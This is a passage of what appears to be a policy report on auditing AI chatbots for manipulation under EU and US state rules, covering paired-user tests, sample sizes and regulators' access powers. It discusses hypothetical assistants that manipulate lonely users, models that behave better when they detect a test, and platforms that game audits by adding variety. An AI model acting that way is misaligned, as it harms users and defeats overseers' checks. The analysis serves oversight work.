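| EU ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes | Probably, since the Commission includes learned manipulation | Doubtful, since each user's harm must be significant | Yes, the company must not offer such a system | Doubtful, since an authority must link the hint to the harm |
| Code of Practice | Yes | Probably, on a broad reading of "strategic distortion" | Unclear, since the company writes its own tiers | Partly, since it must only keep the risk acceptable | Partly, since common benchmarks miss targeted behaviour |
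| Washington's HB 2225 | No, since the rule on techniques protects only minors | Probably, if the hint prolongs an emotional relationship | Yes, no minimum harm | Partly, since "reasonable measures" are enough | Mostly, from transcripts |
| Copy of Google's framework | Yes | No, since the manipulation level concerns misuse | No, since the harm must be severe | No, since the harm never reaches the level that requires action | No, since capability tests do not show how the assistant treats lonely users |

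Each rule has at least one gap or doubtful element, and these differ from rule to rule. Washington's law would provide the best coverage if the user were 16 and the company either knew the user's age or aimed the product at minors. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists general virtual assistants among the exclusions, but the exemption in the law's text is narrower. It applies to stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so an assistant with memory could well be covered by the law.

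The four rules do even less about drift in preferences. Washington's list includes outputs "designed to promote" exclusive reliance on a chatbot for emotional support, but nobody designed the assistant to do that. Much of the advice people now prefer to get from it also isn't emotional. The exaggeration about subscriptions probably costs each user too little for Article 5 to apply. European consumer law would be more useful because it covers decisions about transactions, including whether to cancel a subscription.

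The Code of Practice seems the easiest place to fill these gaps. It already requires a measurable tier for manipulation, so the AI Office could propose tests like these three without new legislation. The tests would still bind only companies that have signed the code, and only for the most capable models.

### Can a number capture autonomy?

A philosopher could object that autonomy cannot be measured in percentage points. Two subscribers may hear the same exaggeration and both stay, one for other reasons and the other because it frightened him. Counting decisions does not distinguish between these cases. A limit also seems to permit whatever falls below it. If a million users a year ask about cancelling, a limit of 5 points could allow almost 50,000 distorted decisions. If manipulation always wrongs its target, the assistant wrongs all of those people.

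Both points are correct, so a number can't define manipulation, but it can determine when a company must stop and investigate. Drink-driving laws use blood alcohol limits in a similar way. A limit doesn't define unfitness to drive, and some drivers are dangerous below it, so many countries also have a general offence of driving while impaired. The limit lets the police deal with most cases without a long argument about each driver's state of mind.

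The main argument for numbers is that companies and authorities tend to neglect duties that nobody can measure. Article 5 is only weak evidence for this, because although no authority appears to have applied its ban on manipulation in 22 months, the enforcement rules have applied only since August. The Code is better evidence. It expressly requires measurable tiers, but OpenAI's public framework gives none for manipulation, and METR, which specialises in measuring AI models, left the space blank in its sample.

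The general ban should therefore remain in force alongside the tests, and passing them should count as evidence in a company's favour but not as proof that it complied. Companies will object that they could pass every published test and still face prosecution. Even Reason Foundation, which wants a defence for companies that act in good faith, would not extend that defence to Washington's rule on manipulative techniques. If a company has passed the tests, a reasonable compromise would be to prosecute it only if it knew of the harm or ignored clear signs of it. For example, a pass should not protect a company whose support staff had forwarded 300 messages from users saying the assistant kept talking when they tried to say goodnight.

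## Auditing whether the requirement is met

A company that has to show its assistant stays below a limit will usually run the tests itself, so someone independent has to check them. How much an auditor can establish depends mostly on their access. Anyone with an ordinary account can catch a hotel bot falsely claiming that rooms are running out. But an auditor can't learn from their own use of an assistant whether it has changed what other people want.

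### Five kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor can establish | Manipulation it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | How the product answers chosen messages | False claims, guilt-tripping, worse advice to one of two matched users | How often real users encounter it |
| Test accounts kept for weeks | How answers change as the memory fills and versions change | Flattery that grows with familiarity, tactics that begin once the system knows a user is lonely | Whether a person would have changed |
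| Conversation logs | How often real users encounter a tactic, and which users | Rare or targeted manipulation | What those users would have done otherwise |
| Training objectives and internal experiments | What the company rewarded, measured and knew | Side effects of optimisation | Whether the current version still behaves this way |
| Randomised withholding of a feature | What the feature does to people | Preference shifts, dependence, lost sleep | Which sentences had the effect |

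Querying a system from outside works well for checking rules that list forbidden outputs. For example, the attorney general's staff could check much of New York's S9051B by chatting as a 15-year-old and keeping the transcripts. But a new account has no history, so testing from one won't reveal behavior that depends on memory.

To test whether an assistant uses its memory to manipulate users, an auditor could open 200 pairs of accounts and have simulated users talk to the assistant every evening for six weeks. In each pair, only one user mentions living alone. If, from the third week, the assistant starts hinting that it has one more thing to say when those users say goodnight, but not when the others do, it is probably responding to what it has stored. Because the users are simulated, the test cannot show whether a real person's tastes would have changed.

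Internal records can show what the company knew. Suppose it once tested goodnight replies with and without the hint, found that the hint kept more users active after 30 days, and left it in. An auditor could not discover that experiment by querying the system, but a record of it would be strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the effect. The training objective alone is weaker evidence, because training on approval or retention doesn't always produce manipulation, so it is mainly useful for deciding where to look.

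Randomised withholding gives the best evidence of causation. The company turns the feature off for a random group of users and compares how late they and the remaining users stay up. This is easier to justify than most experiments on people because it removes a suspected harm instead of adding one.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find risks that ordinary queries miss. For manipulation, the company's training records and experiments are probably more useful than the internals, because they show directly what the company rewarded. Evaluators often get access to neither the internals nor the company's records and experiments. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators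 often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

### Cen and Shah's comparison test

An auditor can still learn a good deal without inspecting the system's internals. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed a test for the algorithms that choose what appears in a social media feed. The test works for any rule that requires an algorithm to behave similarly on the two inputs in each pair on a list. For example, a rule against targeting advertisements by sexual orientation can be expressed as a list of pairs of hypothetical users who differ only in orientation.

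The auditor runs the algorithm on both users in a pair and gets two feeds. From each feed, the auditor estimates θ, a number describing the process that produced it, such as the probability that a post is sceptical of vaccines. The platform fails if the two estimates differ by more than chance would readily explain. With a single number to estimate, it fails when

(θ₁ − θ₂)² × I ≥ (2 ÷ m) × c

Here m is the number of posts in each feed, and I, the Fisher information, measures how much one post reveals about θ. For a yes-or-no feature, I is 1 ÷ (θ₁ × (1 − θ₁)). The cut-off c depends on how often the auditor is willing to accuse an innocent platform, and is 3.84 if that rate is 5%.

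Suppose that 30 of 100 health posts shown to a left-leaning user are sceptical of vaccines, compared with 45 of 100 shown to a matching right-leaning user. The left side of the inequality is 0.15² ÷ 0.21, or 0.107, and the right side is 0.02 × 3.84, or 0.077, so the platform fails. If the right-leaning user were shown 40 sceptical posts instead of 45, the left side would be 0.048 and the platform would pass. With 1,000 posts in each feed, the right side falls to 0.0077, and the platform would fail even with that 10-point difference.

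The rule concerns people's decisions, which the auditor can't observe. Cen and Shah therefore imagine the "most gullible user", the one the feed influences most. Under their assumptions, content has less influence on readers who are sceptical or have already made up their minds. If the most gullible user's beliefs would be practically indistinguishable after either feed, so would everyone else's. The auditor doesn't need personal data or knowledge of how the algorithm works.

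The guarantee assumes that the algorithm draws each post independently, and it is only approximate for a finite number of posts. It also applies only to feeds of the length tested. A 10-point difference passes the test with 100 posts, but it may still affect a user who reads thousands of posts a year.

Repeating the test also raises the risk of a false accusation. If an auditor tests 100 independent pairs and accepts a 5% risk of false accusation for each, a compliant platform will fail at least one test more than 99% of the time. Cen and Shah suggest that the auditor could allow a fixed share of the pairs to fail.

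Cen and Shah also show that a platform can often keep a profitable feed and still pass the test by adding variety, which makes a difference between users harder to detect. They welcome this, since right-leaning users would then also see medical advice from left-leaning outlets. But a platform can also use variety to game the test. In one of their simplified examples, the platform leaves the average content of its feed unchanged and increases the variation until it passes.

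### What must change for chatbots

A chatbot's replies depend on one another and on what the user writes back, so they are not independent draws like the posts in Cen and Shah's model. The auditor should treat a whole conversation as one draw and run each scenario many times from the same starting point.

The auditor should also compare only how often each user receives a manipulative reply, rather than all the wording of the replies. A lonely user and a sociable one should get different answers when they ask what to do this evening, and a test of all the wording would count that difference as a violation. The narrower comparison requires labelling replies as manipulative or not, so errors by the person or software doing the labelling will affect the result.

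A chatbot that manipulates everyone equally would pass a comparison between users, so the auditor also needs a fixed reference. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), which develops Cen and Shah's approach, compares the platform's filtered feed with a reference feed. The first requirement for the assistant already has such a reference, the model before any retention training.

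The burden of proof should also change. Cen and Shah limit false accusations so that regulators don't waste effort on innocent platforms, but a platform then passes whenever the evidence is weak. Under the requirements for the assistant, the company has to prove that it complies. This also closes the loophole, because adding random variety to the replies would make the test harder to pass.

Finally, Cen and Shah's auditor can feed the algorithm any input, including an invented history of past behaviour. Someone with an ordinary chatbot account has to build up that history over many conversations. A company could instead give auditors an interface that loads invented memories into a test account. That would shorten a six-week test to an afternoon, although the auditor should still build up a few accounts the slow way to check that both methods give the same results.

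### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a rule requires manipulation to occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, and an auditor checks a random sample and finds none. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of finding none in n conversations would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 conversations. So about 3,000 conversations with no cases show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. For other limits, the auditor can estimate the sample size needed by dividing 3 by the limit.

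If the audit allows no cases, a product that meets the limit can easily fail. When the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one case 78% of the time. An auditor who wants to pass such products more reliably can allow some cases, as long as they fix the number in advance and use a larger sample.

| Cases allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a product at half the limit passes |
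|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 17 | 25,500 | 90% |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every case and the conversations are independent. Thirty conversations from each of 100 accounts are not independent. If conversations from the same account have even a weak correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 conversations provide only about as much information as 770 independent ones.

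Random sampling works badly for the susceptible 2% of users. If they talk to the chatbot as much as everyone else, a random sample of 3,000 conversations includes only about 60 of theirs. Finding no manipulation in those 60 shows only that the rate in that group is below about 5%. The auditor would need to sample 150,000 conversations to get 3,000 from that group.

A limit on the overall rate doesn't protect this group either, because manipulating so few users barely changes that rate. The limit has to apply to the group separately, and the auditor has to sample the group directly.

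Simulated users require the fewest conversations, since all 3,000 can be with lonely users. To use real conversations, the auditor needs a way to find susceptible users. If a short questionnaire produced a pool in which 40% of users were susceptible instead of 2%, 7,500 conversations would be enough. However, the questionnaire might miss people whom the chatbot has learned to recognise by other signs.

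Direct sampling matters even more for measuring effects. If the goodnight hint makes 2% of users lose two hours of sleep a week, the average loss across all users is 2.4 minutes. If weekly sleep has a standard deviation of about three hours, an experiment that withheld the hint at random would need about 118,000 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that average effect. Among susceptible users, about 50 per group would be enough, provided the auditor identified them before the experiment rather than by who stayed up. A company with 50 million users could run either experiment, but few outside auditors could recruit 236,000 people.

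### Outside evaluators, monitoring and incident reports

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators assess their models for each systemic risk, including harmful manipulation. A company may skip this external evaluation if its model is similar to one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

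Under the Code, evaluators must get "adequate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for not specifying what appropriate access means, though it does give examples. Access can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Information can include the standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. But the Code grants most of this only "as appropriate", so a company could offer queries alone and argue that they suit the risk. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would be enough for the 3,000 conversations but not for a study of drifting preferences.

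The Code also requires evaluations to be rigorous, meaning accurate within the test, relevant to the world outside it, and reproducible. It mentions "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power as ways to show accuracy, but gives no numbers. The company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples from each evaluation. If 1% of the test conversations contain manipulation, there is about a 5% chance that five samples will include one that does. The AI Office can ask for many more samples, and it should do so for evaluations of manipulation.

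After release, signatories must monitor what the model does, including in their own products. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and logging that protects privacy. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model and to its least restricted version, again unless the model is similar enough to a safe one. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

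Serious incidents have their own deadlines. A company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and keep the records for at least five years. The report should analyse the root cause and mention related patterns, such as near misses. These reports could expose a chatbot that encourages people in despair, but an hour of lost sleep is not a serious incident, however many users lose one, so monitoring would have to detect that kind of harm.

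### What the AI Office can demand

Outside evaluators under the Code see only what the company agrees to show them, but the AI Office can compel access. Its powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can evaluate a model itself if the information a company supplies is insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risks.

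The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what a company may have to provide for such an evaluation, including the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. Evaluators can be given as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so the company can't learn which prompts they used and train the model to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

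Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for model providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

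For manipulation, the powers over finished products matter more, because they cover memory, standing instructions and conversation logs. The summer 2026 amendments from the Council of the EU (2026) let the AI Office enter a company's premises in the Union, copy its records and question its staff. The Office can also order a company to explain its system and preserve data, and it can appoint outside auditors. A company that doesn't cooperate risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. These powers cover chatbots whose provider also developed the model, and any AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine.

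An investigator could therefore obtain the results of the company's old experiment on goodnight replies. The articles on these powers don't mention ordering a new randomised experiment, which would provide the most useful evidence of drifting preferences. But a company under investigation can offer commitments that the AI Office can make binding, and these could include withholding a feature from a random group of users.

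The AI Office may respond too slowly. When a national authority asks it to look into a product, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A company that updates its product weekly could release 17 versions in that time.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) gives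 the deadline as January 2027, so no audit of ChatGPT under these rules is due yet.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. Its designation rests on the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function, but most use of ChatGPT is conversation that may involve no search (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. That reading seems sensible, because users see a single assistant that may search the web in one reply and not in the next. Without it, the audits could examine how ChatGPT ranks news sites but leave out how it behaves in conversation, including how it says goodbye to users.

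Researchers vetted by the authorities will be able to request data to study systemic risks, which include risks to elections, minors and mental well-being. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers without vetting may use only data that is public on the service, which helps them study posts on a social network but is of little use for studying private conversations. A vetted researcher could ask for the results of an experiment OpenAI has already run, but probably couldn't require OpenAI to run a new one.

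### Audits under American state law

The independent audits under California's new law on chatbots and children could have the same weakness as its risk assessments. If only severe psychological harm counts, as in the bill's July version, an auditor could approve the goodnight hint. New York lists forbidden outputs and can check for them without the company's records. Neither approach replaces an experiment when the concern is drifting preferences.

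### Privacy, payment and weekly updates

Logs are the best evidence of how a chatbot treats real users, but they contain things people may have told nobody else. Someone who describes their divorce, job and town is easy to identify even with their name removed. The auditor's software can run on the company's own servers and release only counts, and reviewers can read a small sample of flagged passages from users who have agreed to it. The company might leave out conversations that reflect badly on it, so a regulator should be able to compare the counts with the original records.

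Finding susceptible users creates a further risk, because anyone who wants to exploit lonely customers could use a list of them. The auditor, not the company, should hold the list and delete it after the audit. For many questions, the auditor can use simulated users instead, so no list is needed.

Auditors who hope a company will hire them again have a reason not to upset it. The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company, but doesn't specify whether one large fee creates it. The Commission's rules for its own experts are more specific, taking into account any contract with the company or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Applied strictly, those rules might exclude most people who know how to test these models. It would be better for companies to pay into a common fund and for the regulator to choose the auditor. The regulator could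 also occasionally plant a known fault in a test chatbot to see which auditors find it. Orrick notes that the AI Office can already recover its costs from a company if it finds a breach.

Models may also behave better when they detect a test, so auditors should make test accounts look ordinary and compare the results with logs from real use.

Frequent updates are harder to deal with. Cen and Shah point out that their method still works after the algorithm changes. The auditor can therefore run the same test again, but an earlier pass doesn't show that the new version complies. The Code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner after a material change. A company with weekly releases could release 26 versions in six months.

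An automated test of 3,000 conversations can run on every version, but slower checks can't. For those, the auditor could choose five of the year's 52 releases at random, without telling the company in advance. If the goodnight hint appeared in half the releases, the auditor would miss it only about 2.5% of the time. If it appeared in only five, the auditor would have a 41% chance of examining at least one of them. This works only if the company keeps every version in working order, together with its memory settings and standing instructions, so the auditor can still test the March version in June.
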